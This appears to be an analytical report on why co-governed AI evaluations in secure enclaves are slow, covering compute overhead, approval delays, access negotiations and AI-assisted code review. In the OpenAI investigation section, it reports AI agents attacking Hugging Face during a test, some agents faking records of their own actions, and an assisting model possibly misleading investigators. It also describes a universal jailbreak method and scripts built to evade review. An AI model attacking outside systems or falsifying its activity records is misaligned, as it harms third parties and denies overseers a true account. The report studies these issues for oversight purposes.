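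Much of that difference comes from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each request from the processor to start a GPU calculation crosses an encrypted channel, and Asad and Grunseid found that this increased the time per request from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. They also simulated a language model that makes about 181 such requests for each piece of text it generates. When the software sent the requests one at a time, each step took 2.41 times as long in the enclave as outside it. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single request, each step took 1.04 times as long.

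They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably would like enclaves to look practical, but they publish the bad configurations along with the good ones. They also admit that an early, uncontrolled run showed a 16% penalty on a workload whose real penalty was 2%, because they hadn't restarted the machine between tests. Any single overhead figure, including NVIDIA's, therefore needs some caution.

The overhead may be larger for evaluations than for chatbots. On systems with several GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found the highest overhead when the model reads a lot and writes little, as in a multiple-choice test with long questions and one-letter answers. The GPUs also have to encrypt everything they send each other, and larger batches don't reduce this overhead when such traffic takes up much of the running time. Frontier models need many GPUs, so the results from a single H100 may not apply to them.

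None of these percentages includes everything an enclave adds. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation or the time to start the machine, which could matter more than the slowdown for a very short evaluation. Nobody has published the overhead for Google's own serving software either, which ran Gemini in the 2026 pilots. An evaluator planning a run on that type of machine would do better to allow for a 20% slowdown than for 5%.

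### When the approvers aren't on a call

On the 2024 call, the review lasted only as long as people spent working on it. A review by email can last much longer than the work itself, because a reviewer may take two days to get round to 20 minutes of reading. A simple model shows how this waiting grows with the number of people who have to approve. Two organisations may easily need five approvals between them, if each wants an engineer and a security specialist to look at the code and one also consults a lawyer.

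Suppose the approvers' reply times are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of one day. An approver who has not replied yet is then equally likely to reply in the next hour, however long the researcher has already waited.

If the researcher asks the approvers one after another, their delays add up, so the average wait is 2 days for two approvers, 3 for three and 5 for five. If the researcher asks them all at once, the wait lasts until the slowest reply. With two approvers, the first reply comes after half a day on average, because either of them could send it. Under this distribution, time already spent waiting doesn't shorten the expected remaining wait, so the other approver takes another full day on average, for a total of 1.5 days. With n approvers, the average wait is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n days, or about 1.8 days for three and 2.3 days for five.

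So far, we have assumed that every approver says yes. Suppose instead that each approver accepts a draft with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that any refusal means a new draft, which all of them must review. All n approvers accept a given draft with probability 0.8ⁿ, so the parties need 1/0.8ⁿ drafts on average, or about 1.6 for two approvers, 2.0 for three and 3.1 for five.

The last two columns of the table combine the delays with the refusals. When the approvers reply in sequence, the researcher starts again as soon as one refuses. When they reply in parallel, the researcher waits for all the comments before revising. Neither column includes the time spent revising.

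| Approvers | Days if all accept, in sequence | Days if all accept, in parallel | Average number of drafts | Days with refusals, in sequence | Days with refusals, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 7.0 |

Asking all the approvers at once saves a lot of time, but it doesn't reduce the delay from refusals. With five approvers replying in parallel, slow replies alone take 2.3 days, and refusals raise the total to 7.

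With these waits, agreement can take longer than the test even when the run is long. If two approvers reply in parallel and both accept, the average wait of 36 hours is 78% of the total time for a ten-hour run, compared with 4% when everyone is on a call. Most of that wait requires no work from anyone, and a researcher with other work to do may not mind it. The delay matters more when an evaluator has to finish before a model's release date.

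The one-day average and the 80% acceptance rate are invented, and the other assumptions are doubtful too:

- Delays aren't independent. If all the approvers are waiting for the same security specialist, or are all away over the same holiday, their replies arrive together and asking more people adds less delay than the table suggests.
- Real delays probably include more very long ones than an exponential distribution allows. It gives an approver less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking two weeks to reply, whereas anyone can take two weeks off. This makes the slowest of five replies slower than the model predicts.
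- Reviewers who refuse a draft usually explain why, so the second draft should have a better chance than the first. Several reviewers may also object to the same flaw, and one revision would satisfy them all. Either way, the parties would need fewer drafts.
- Some objections don't go away. An owner that will not let anyone test a model without its safety training will refuse the fifth draft as firmly as the first, and the model has no room for that.

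The first and third make the table too pessimistic, and the second makes it too optimistic. Nobody has published the reply times that would show which effect is stronger.

Committees also add delay because proposals have to wait for a meeting. If a committee meets at fixed intervals and a proposal arrives at a random moment, the proposal waits half an interval on average, which is about 15 days for a monthly meeting and six and a half weeks for a quarterly one. If the committee refuses, the proposal waits a whole interval for the next meeting. At the same acceptance rate of 0.8, this raises the average wait for a monthly committee to about 23 days. Whether the members discuss the proposal for ten minutes or an hour makes almost no difference to the total.

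Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* applies this reasoning to companies that want to use generative AI. It criticises a consultancy's white paper that recommends at least seven oversight bodies, and points out that even a modest project could take months if it needs approval from four bodies that meet monthly or quarterly. On the assumptions above, approval from four committees in sequence takes two months on average if they meet monthly and six if they meet quarterly. If all four consider the proposal in parallel, the averages fall to about 24 days and 10 weeks.

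The article is an opinion piece about decisions inside one company, and it measures no delays. It also notes that reviewers who know others are checking the same proposal may check it less carefully, an effect the arithmetic doesn't include. Adding approvers could therefore add delay without adding much protection.

The committee arithmetic may also overstate the delay. People know when the committee meets and aim for that date, so they wait less than half the interval between meetings, although a deadline for papers a week beforehand would cancel some of that gain. A committee is also more likely to approve a project as a whole than to approve each computation separately. But if every script did go to a monthly committee, twenty successive computations would take well over a year and a half.

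### Is procedure really the main bottleneck?

Trask and colleagues claim, based on the 2024 pilot, that human coordination is now the main bottleneck. The pilot timed the approval of one script but did not time any legal agreements, so it gives some support to the part of the claim about code review and none to the part about legal agreements.

The claim compares people's time with the enclave's overhead, which is only a fraction of T, so it is easier to defend than a claim about the whole running time. At 5% overhead, a job that would take nine hours outside an enclave takes about 27 minutes longer inside it, which is as long as the agreement took in 2024. At 2%, the overhead reaches 27 minutes for a job of about 22 hours. At the 20% that Wang and colleagues' results suggest, it does so for a job of two and a quarter hours. So if an overnight benchmark needs only one half-hour call for approval,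 and the software is poorly tuned, the enclave will add more time than the call. If approval takes several rounds, or a few days of waiting for replies, it will add more time than the enclave.

But there are technical obstacles besides overhead. Parts of Gemini's code are proprietary, and larger models need multi-machine enclaves that have yet to be built. Faster approval would solve neither problem. For an owner whose model doesn't fit on one GPU, the main bottleneck may still be technical.

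In *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer of OpenMined's software describes interviews and workshops with AI labs, non-profits, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023, and concludes that the main sources of friction were "not computational, but interpretive and organizational". Even when the enclave worked as intended, people struggled to interpret its technical guarantees and were unsure how it would enforce the policies they had agreed on. The designer doesn't say how many people took part or how long these problems delayed them. The account also comes from inside OpenMined, so it doesn't independently confirm what OpenMined's other staff report.

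Trask and colleagues write that the first pilots, in 2026, needed a high level of joint human coordination, and OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on an unfamiliar system. But neither OpenMined nor Isaac and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's announcement, give any durations.

The claim that agreeing takes longer than running the test is plausible for a small evaluation of a model that fits on one GPU, and for any study that needs many separate approvals. If PySyft's shared project log records times, the parties to the next pilot could provide better evidence by publishing when the researcher submitted each computation, when each reviewer first opened it, and when each approved or refused it. They wouldn't have to reveal any code or questions, and the times would show how much of the delay was reading and how much was waiting.

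## Agreement before and after the run: contracts, scope, security review and publication

A log of review times would start only when a researcher submitted a computation. By then, the two organisations would have decided to work together, signed a contract, connected their networks and settled what the evaluator could ask. After the run, they might still have to agree on what the evaluator could publish.

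Some of the delay at these stages is work, such as an engineer spending two days checking a network design. Some is bargaining, as when two lawyers exchange drafts of a liability clause. The rest is waiting, while a contract sits in somebody's inbox. It helps to tell these apart, because hiring more reviewers speeds up the work and starting earlier lets some of the waiting overlap with other tasks, but neither resolves a disagreement.

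| Decision | Who usually makes it | What they protect | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to collaborate | Senior managers | Reputation and staff time | Waiting |
| Legal agreement | Lawyers, then an executive who can sign | Trade secrets, and promises already made to others | Bargaining |
| Security review | Security and network engineers | Weights, test questions and internal systems | Work, plus waiting for specialists |
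| Scope | Research leads, advised by lawyers | For the owner, matters it wants to keep private; for the evaluator, the chance of a useful answer | Bargaining |
| Publication | Researchers, lawyers and press officers | For the owner, trade secrets and reputation; for the evaluator, freedom to report | Work and bargaining |

Organisations divide these jobs differently, so the table shows a plausible arrangement, inferred from what each decision puts at risk.

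### Before the run

Doing nothing is easiest for an owner at the first stage, when the parties are deciding whether to work together. An evaluator could wait weeks without anyone refusing. Google's decision to take part in the 2026 pilots seems to have involved people much more senior than the engineers, since Trask and colleagues thank six people at Google DeepMind for their leadership.

The legal agreement sets out who must keep what secret and who pays if something goes wrong. The parties' existing promises to outsiders can limit what they can offer each other. For example, AVERI got its prompts from suppliers under strict non-disclosure terms, so a contract that let Google read them might have breached those terms.

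A contract can cover more than one evaluation. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe voluntary testing agreements between developers and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also write that CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, assessed 30 models in two years. At that pace, it could hardly negotiate from scratch for every model, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing. Much of the legal delay therefore probably falls on the first evaluation between two organisations, which puts new evaluators at a disadvantage.

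Each side reviews the other's security. The owner's engineers want to know whether the evaluator's staff and computers are safe, and the evaluator wants to know who could see its questions. Much of this is real work, but it can also involve long waits if one specialist has to approve every firewall change.

Scope covers the questions the evaluator may investigate, the version of the model it gets and how much of the model's inner workings it can see. The parties can trade these against other things the evaluator needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show this with simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many of the model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was, to find combinations that performed equally well.

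The value of access to the model's layers, compared with more queries or a larger auditing network, depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the layers in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the layers was decisive for detecting a developer that had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input. In detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see.

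An owner that refuses to open up its model could therefore offer more queries or computing power instead, and the evaluator should accept this for some audits. But it is a poor substitute if the evaluator suspects the owner of tampering with the answers. The first two tasks used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained themselves, so their results show that such trades are possible, but not how many extra queries or how much computing power a contract for a large model should specify.

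### The findings of RUSI's taskforce

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank that had set up a taskforce on outside access to leading AI models. They consulted 39 experts, both individually and in three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The experts included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies.

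They found that decisions about access are ad hoc, security expectations are inconsistent, and people describe levels of access differently across agreements. No international standard existed when they wrote. Developers hold back access because they worry about security, so evaluators lack information they need. Without shared terms, the parties to each new contract may have to define "grey-box access" before they can decide whether to grant it.

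Hurel and colleagues suggest adopting three levels of access that other researchers had proposed. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each word, and may let the evaluator train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data.

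They also rate the risks of each kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because someone could remove its safety training or plant a back door. Sending prompts is among the least dangerous, but anyone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. So a security team has something to check even when the evaluator asks only for the access an ordinary customer gets.

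For each of seven risks, such as theft of the model or stolen passwords, they list technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and say who is responsible. The developer is always responsible for the technical safeguards. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the contractual safeguards for all seven risks and the procedural safeguards for six. A developer can therefore encrypt its weights without asking anyone, but both parties have to agree on the evaluator's security training, how soon it must report a dangerous discovery, and when it must delete its data.

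Adopting the full list would probably make a first agreement slower. It would save time later if several developers accepted the same assessment of an evaluator's security instead of each requiring a new one. Hurel and colleagues call for common standards but don't estimate how much time these would save.

The paper's evidence has limits. Google, one of the companies whose access decisions are at issue, supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers but leaves out testing by government regulators. It reports what experts said, without counting refused requests or timing successful ones. It's good evidence that people on both sides of these negotiations see the lack of standards as a problem, but it doesn't show how many days of delay the problem causes.

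### The 2026 investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains their findings, the terms of access and a dated timeline.

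The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and used no enclave, so this was not co-governance in the technical sense, but the two sides had to settle the same matters of scope, data and publication. They reached agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work at 6:30 that evening. The timeline in the report's appendix begins that day, so it doesn't show how long the negotiation took.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions:

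1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside OpenAI or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so the three researchers could report what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI had handled it well.

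The terms also fell short of what METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and spoke at some length with nine researchers, but they couldn't query the main model in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

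A narrow scope can give the public basic facts sooner, as METR also recognised. The limits were also consistent with each other. Transcripts can show what the agents did in July, and the agreement had already excluded the question of what they would do in other circumstances, which requires running the model to answer.

OpenAI was more generous with computing. It gave the investigators credits they value at roughly $400,000 and, over the three visits, raised tenfold the limit on how much text they could process per minute. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators needed a model's help. OpenAI's safety filters at first interfered with this work because the transcripts were full of hacking, so the company provided a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without those filters. But GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and the investigators write that they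 can't rule out that it misled them.

### How the parties bargained over data

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI and asked for more. OpenAI provided about 200 more and a full copy of the agents' message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

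On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of data, but offered to publish without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to have them publish without it and said that reconstructing the data would take substantial additional time. The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August to work with what they had. In their next draft, they warned that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the agents' activity related to the attack.

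OpenAI then repeated their check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it. It invited them back for 15 and 16 August and gave them a second set of about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. By their estimate, the combined set covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators had no power to demand data, but they could say publicly that their data was incomplete. That may have helped them, since a report with such a warning would have been less useful to OpenAI too. Or OpenAI may simply have needed two weeks to collect the transcripts. In either case, the delay improved the report, so not all of it should be counted as time lost to bargaining.

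### What OpenAI could remove from the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of the investigators' methods to protect its intellectual property.

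As a safeguard under the agreement, the report opens with the investigators' statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important that they weren't allowed to describe. They say it did not, except where the text notes it. Readers can't check this, but the arrangement gave the investigators some leverage, because they could have written a less favourable statement if OpenAI had removed a major finding.

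OpenAI could also suggest changes beyond its redactions, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from allowing similar investigations. They say this pressure affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator in a co-governed evaluation could feel the same pressure if it hoped to test the owner's next model.

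A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. The two views differ mainly in what they compare it with. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI shared a lot for a voluntary disclosure. But an accident investigator who had to agree the questions with the airline would be in a much weaker position than the board's staff.

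### How long publication review took

OpenAI commented on four drafts:

| Investigators sent a draft | OpenAI replied | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 2 August | 1 day |
| 7 August | 12 August | 5 days |
| 19 August | 20 August | 1 day |
| 21 August | 24 August | 3 days |

That makes about ten days, compared with six days of investigation at OpenAI's offices. The whole process, from the agreement on 29 July to publication on 26 August, took 28 days.

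In the last ten of those days, after the final visit, the investigators spent about three days rewriting the report and one revising it. OpenAI had it for about four days, in two rounds. The other two days passed between OpenAI's final edits and the joint release of the investigators' report and OpenAI's own. Even if OpenAI had replied instantly, publication would have taken about six days.

The dates don't show how much of OpenAI's time was spent reading and how much was spent waiting. The five days in August included some work, because OpenAI checked the coverage of the transcripts then. Ten days is probably fast for a review of this kind. OpenAI was in a public crisis and wanted to release its own report on the same day. An owner with no deadline, or with an embarrassing result to discuss, might take much longer.

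The parties to an evaluation could settle more of the terms in advance. PySyft's output policies don't cover what a recipient may publish. Unless the contract does, the parties have to negotiate publication after they know the result, when an owner with a bad score has an incentive to dispute the wording.

### Evaluation windows before a release

The extra visits made a large difference to the findings. After the second visit, the investigators still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They discovered only on the third visit that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions.

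OpenAI could extend the investigation because no product launch depended on it. When an evaluator tests a model before release, the launch date is usually the deadline. Any delay in signing the contract or approving the code then shortens the time left for testing, unless the company postpones the launch.

Suppose an evaluator has 14 days and wants to make five runs, each based on the results of the last. If two approvers reply in parallel with an average delay of one day each, as in the earlier model, each run waits an average of a day and a half for approval. Approving all five takes about 7.5 days, more than half the window, even if nobody refuses. The numbers are invented, but in any fixed window, the more often the parties must consent, the less testing the evaluator can do.

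The model may also change in the meantime. Hurel and colleagues note that evaluators who test before release typically get development checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. A new checkpoint is a new asset, so both parties would have to approve the same code again. If they don't repeat the tests, the published results describe a model that the company never released.

Security advice tends to shorten access windows. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically and time limits on attempts to break a model's safeguards, since forgotten accounts are a common way in for attackers. These precautions are sensible, but their effect on the evaluator depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the parties sign the contract, a slow firewall change uses up the evaluator's time, which doesn't happen if it starts when the evaluator can first run a test.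 The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving evaluators sufficient time but leaves such details open.

A longer relationship allows some kinds of testing that a single short window may not. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two institutes' teams built a system that improves attacks on a model step by step. They used it to turn a weaker attack into a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. This would be hard under an agreement that allowed only one approved script and one result.

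### How much of this an enclave removes

Beers and Toner write that outside research on sensitive data usually needs lengthy legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on the questions. They say the researchers in the Dailymotion study never saw the data, which "precluded the need for extensive legal review". Trask and colleagues also kept each side's secrets hidden, but they still call legal agreements a bottleneck.

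Both can be right, partly because they make different comparisons. Beers and Toner compare the study with one in which the company hands over its data, while Trask and colleagues compare the time spent on agreement with the enclave's overhead. Suppose a normal agreement takes 60 days and hiding the data reduces this to ten. Most of the legal work is gone, as Beers and Toner say, but ten days is still far longer than the few minutes or hours the enclave adds to a run.

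The two projects also needed different agreements. The researchers who studied Dailymotion had no secret data of their own to protect, but in 2026 both parties had secrets. The lawyers in 2026 may have had less to say about copies of the data and more about what would happen if the enclave failed. The technology was also new to them, so a second agreement might go faster.

Neither claim includes a duration, so we can't tell how many days an enclave saves, or whether it saved any in 2026.

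An enclave probably helps most with the parts of an agreement that deal with copying. If the evaluator never holds the weights, the owner has less reason to inspect the evaluator's offices or demand proof that the weights were deleted. But somebody then has to review the enclave's software and attestation reports. RUSI's list is consistent with this. It recommends enclaves against two of its seven risks, theft of the model and accidental exposure, and recommends contract terms for both as well.

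Enclaves help less with scope. By approving the code, the parties settle exactly what a run will do, which can prevent later arguments, but they still have to agree on which questions are worth asking. They can also settle the output in advance when it is a score. This is much harder when the evaluator needs to explore, as the investigators did at OpenAI, where they had to read the agents' messages to find out which ones mattered. An enclave might have stopped the investigators from taking transcripts away, but OpenAI would still have wanted to decide how many of the 100 passages they could publish.

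## Making each review quicker

When every run needs its own review, saving even a few minutes on each would add up. Agreement took 26 minutes 52 seconds in the 2024 pilot, but nobody recorded how that time divided between writing, explaining and reading the script. Several remedies could shorten these steps or the preparation before them, all by giving reviewers something to rely on so that they can read less.

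### Rehearsing on mocks

In the earlier model, five approvers replying in parallel, each with a 0.8 probability of accepting a draft, needed 7 days on average. If rehearsing the code on mock assets raised that probability to 0.9, they would need just under 4 days. For two approvers, the same improvement would save only about half a day. Both probabilities are invented, but failed drafts clearly add more delay when more people have to approve.

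Mocks prevent refusals over mistakes such as misspelt column names or results in the wrong format. They also let the researcher show reviewers a sample result, such as the score from a trial run on three invented questions. Trask and colleagues write that the mocks in the 2024 pilot helped people in both organisations agree on the evaluation without exposing the real assets. Mocks can't help when a reviewer objects to what the test is meant to find out.

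A rehearsal is only useful if the mock resembles the real asset. Suppose the mock questions are one sentence long, but some of the real ones include passages too long for the model to accept. The script works in rehearsal but fails in the enclave, so both parties have to approve a corrected version. A more realistic mock would have exposed the problem earlier, but it would also have revealed more about the secret questions to the other party.

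That failure wastes time without exposing anything. The greater danger is that a reviewer treats a clean rehearsal as proof that the script is safe. A dishonest researcher could write a script that returns only a score when there are three questions, but also returns the model's answers when there are 200. A rehearsal with three mock questions would look perfect. Rehearsing with mocks gives good evidence that a script works, but a reviewer still has to read the script to find out whether it leaks.

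The 2026 procedure lets the parties skip building a mock when the model has a standard interface, such as one that takes a prompt and returns text. The evaluator can reuse code it has already tested on other models, and the owner's reviewer sees familiar commands instead of having to learn a new format.

A standard interface fixes only the form of requests and replies. The model's owner may still add hidden instructions to every prompt or limit the length of answers, and either could change the score even if the evaluator's code stays the same. The evaluator therefore has to ask about these settings.

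### Delegating the rebuild

Trask and colleagues would let a party delegate rebuilding the enclave's software to an auditor, another participant or an independent specialist. The party would then only have to compare hashes, which takes far less time than building an operating system.

Delegation mostly saves preparation time. The enclave's software doesn't have to change between runs, so the parties need a new rebuild only when they adopt a new version. If ten evaluators each spent two days rebuilding the same version, sharing one rebuild would save them 18 days in total. It would save no time on later scripts that run on the same software. In the 2024 pilot, the system also checked the enclave automatically before each operation, so this work can have taken little of the 26:52.

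The parties now rely on the delegate to have actually rebuilt the software. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a substitution, but the parties may each assume that someone else has done the rebuild. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the owner's engineers did it, and the engineers assume that a university did. Everyone finds that the report matches the hash published by the software's supplier, but nobody has checked that the hash came from the published source code. Having two named rebuilders publish their results separately would make this much less likely.

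Delegating the rebuild is also safer than delegating the verdict, because a party that compares the hashes itself can notice a mismatch that the delegate missed or hid. Neither kind of delegation would have helped with the operating system in the 2026 pilots, because no delegate could have reproduced it without the private signing keys.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes attacks published that year, which imply that attestation is no more trustworthy than the people with physical access to the machine.

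### A lock icon for enclaves

Participants in the 2024 pilot saw a lot of technical detail and asked for simpler summaries of what the system guaranteed. On the call, they mentioned the lock that web browsers show beside an address so that users don't have to read the certificates behind it. They wanted something similar for checking the integrity of an enclave's result. In 2026, Trask and colleagues adopted the idea as the eventual goal for the industry, along with standard attestation checks that need almost no human effort.

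A lock would save the time people spend interpreting hashes and certificates, or having an engineer explain them. Reading the script would still take just as long. Nobody timed the explanations in 2024, so it's unclear whether a lock would save one minute per review or ten.

The browser's lock means that the connection is encrypted and the server has a valid certificate for the address shown, but the website may still be dishonest. A criminal who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it, and the browser will show the same lock as for the real bank. Search Engine Journal quotes Chrome's developers as saying that nearly all phishing sites use encrypted connections and therefore display the lock.

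Many people misunderstand the browser lock icon. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research knew what it meant. In another survey, published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63% of 463 respondents knew or thought they knew what it meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning. Google had already redesigned the lock in 2016 because people misunderstood it, and in 2023 it announced that Chrome would replace it with a neutral settings icon. The lock is therefore an odd model for a paper with many authors at Google, although they refer to its convenience and don't claim that people understand it.

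An enclave lock would have the same limitation as a browser's padlock, which a phishing site can display with a genuine certificate. The lock could show that a genuine chip is running the expected software, but it would appear whether the evaluation script returned only the score or the answers as well. It would also appear if the script ran on the wrong version of the model. A dishonest party could therefore get the lock using a genuine enclave.

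Engineers reviewing an evaluation would probably understand this better than the general public, but some of the approvers may be lawyers or managers. For them, words may work better than a symbol. *It builds trust with the customers*, a study of the browser padlock, concludes that a more detailed panel that opens separately is likely to explain connection security better. An enclave's panel might read: "The software matches the version your security team approved on 3 March. This check does not cover the evaluation script."

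Warnings may also be more useful than reassurance. SlashGear's *Why Google Chrome Is Replacing Its Unnecessary Lock Icon* reports that 97% of Google's traffic was encrypted by May 2023, and argues that it is more important for users to know when a site lacks protection than when it has it. Enclaves are still rare in AI evaluation, so a sign that one is in use is still useful to a reviewer. But a failed check should at least stop the run, because a hurried reviewer may not notice a missing icon.

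Somebody also has to decide which software an indicator treats as "expected". Browsers come with lists of the authorities whose certificates they accept, so most users never have to choose. If the model owner or its cloud service chose the accepted hashes, the evaluator's indicator would mainly show that the owner had approved the software. Each party should be able to set its own list, even if most copy one from an auditor they trust.

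### Interfaces for approvers who don't read code

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes a more ambitious attempt to make computations understandable. Its author led the design of PyGrid, OpenMined's platform for research across organisations that don't share their raw data. After the 2021–2023 interviews and workshops, the designer worked with OpenMined's founder and head of engineering on ways to turn an evaluation into something several organisations could discuss and govern together.

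They explored three main prototypes:

- On a voting screen, the parties could see a project's context and conditions and vote yes or no on each computation that affected their data. They could also chat, and a scale showed which way the votes were leaning.
- In a project workspace, the evaluator could describe the purpose of the work, list the software the enclave would need, divide the code into tasks and try it on mock data before submitting it.
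- A pipeline view showed non-technical approvers how a computation would affect their data, and showed the evaluator how far a request had got.

The voting screen could shorten explanations by keeping the code, its purpose and the discussion in one place. The pipeline view could also reduce waiting, because an evaluator who knows which approval is missing can follow up with the right person. Both would address the problems of interpretation and organisation that the designer reported.

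But the designer's account gives no timings and doesn't compare reviews with and without the prototypes, so we can't tell whether any of them saved time. The designer says the ideas informed the 2024 pilot, but its participants still wanted less technical detail. Perhaps the ideas were good and the pilot's software didn't fully implement them, or perhaps they left the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

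An approver who uses the pipeline view relies on its description matching the code. If the researcher writes "returns the total score" and the script also returns the answers, a lawyer who reads only the description will approve a leak. Generating the description from the policies that PySyft enforces, such as the list of recipients and output fields, would be safer, but somebody would still have to check what the script puts in each field.

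A drawback of the voting scale is that an approver who sees four votes in favour before opening the code has a reason to skim it. Hiding everyone's vote until the last one is in could keep the reviews more independent, but it would make the voting screen less helpful for reaching a consensus.

### AI-assisted review

An AI system could also read the script and point out problems to the human reviewer. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can search and run code as well as read it, have become much better at this in 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on proposed code changes that contained known bugs, without telling them that the bugs were there. Each agent ranked its findings by severity, and a bug counted as caught if it was among the top five.

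The main benchmark had 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. For about half of these, human reviewers had caught the bug before the project accepted the change, and for the rest, people found it only later. The table shows the share of bugs that three of the models each caught, with cost and time averaged over the two groups.

| Model | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs found only later | Cost per review | Time per review |
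|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 | 10 minutes |

Overall, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. At $3 each, reviews would add little to the cost of an evaluation that involves two organisations' lawyers.

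These results may not carry over to evaluation scripts. Yang and colleagues measured how well agents find accidental bugs, but a reviewer in a co-governed evaluation must also look for deliberate leaks. The agents were much better at finding bugs visible in the changed lines than at finding bugs that required wider knowledge of the project. An extra output field called "answers" is easy to see, but an agent might not flag it without context showing that the questions are secret and that the answers would reveal them. The agents' performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required such knowledge to find.

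Agents can also be misled by descriptions of what code does. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A dishonest researcher could write "only the total leaves the enclave" above a line that releases much more. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns, so they often had no independent evidence of what it did.

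The evidence that AI review saves time is weaker than the evidence that it finds bugs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review short programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. The developers did some reviews without help and started others from a review by ChatGPT. In a third set, they received a review that correctly identified every planted flaw, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

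Even the complete review saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised and looked mostly at the parts of the code it flagged. With its help they found more minor problems than developers working alone, but they didn't find more of the serious ones. ChatGPT then used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, but that doesn't explain why the complete review saved no time. The experiment covered only 72 reviews, so it could have missed a small time saving.

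Workplace studies also give mixed results. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) followed ten projects in which 238 people had access to an AI reviewer. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, and most of those surveyed saw a minor improvement in the code, but changes took longer to close. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company generally preferred AI-led reviews, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They also worried about false alarms and whether to trust the tool.

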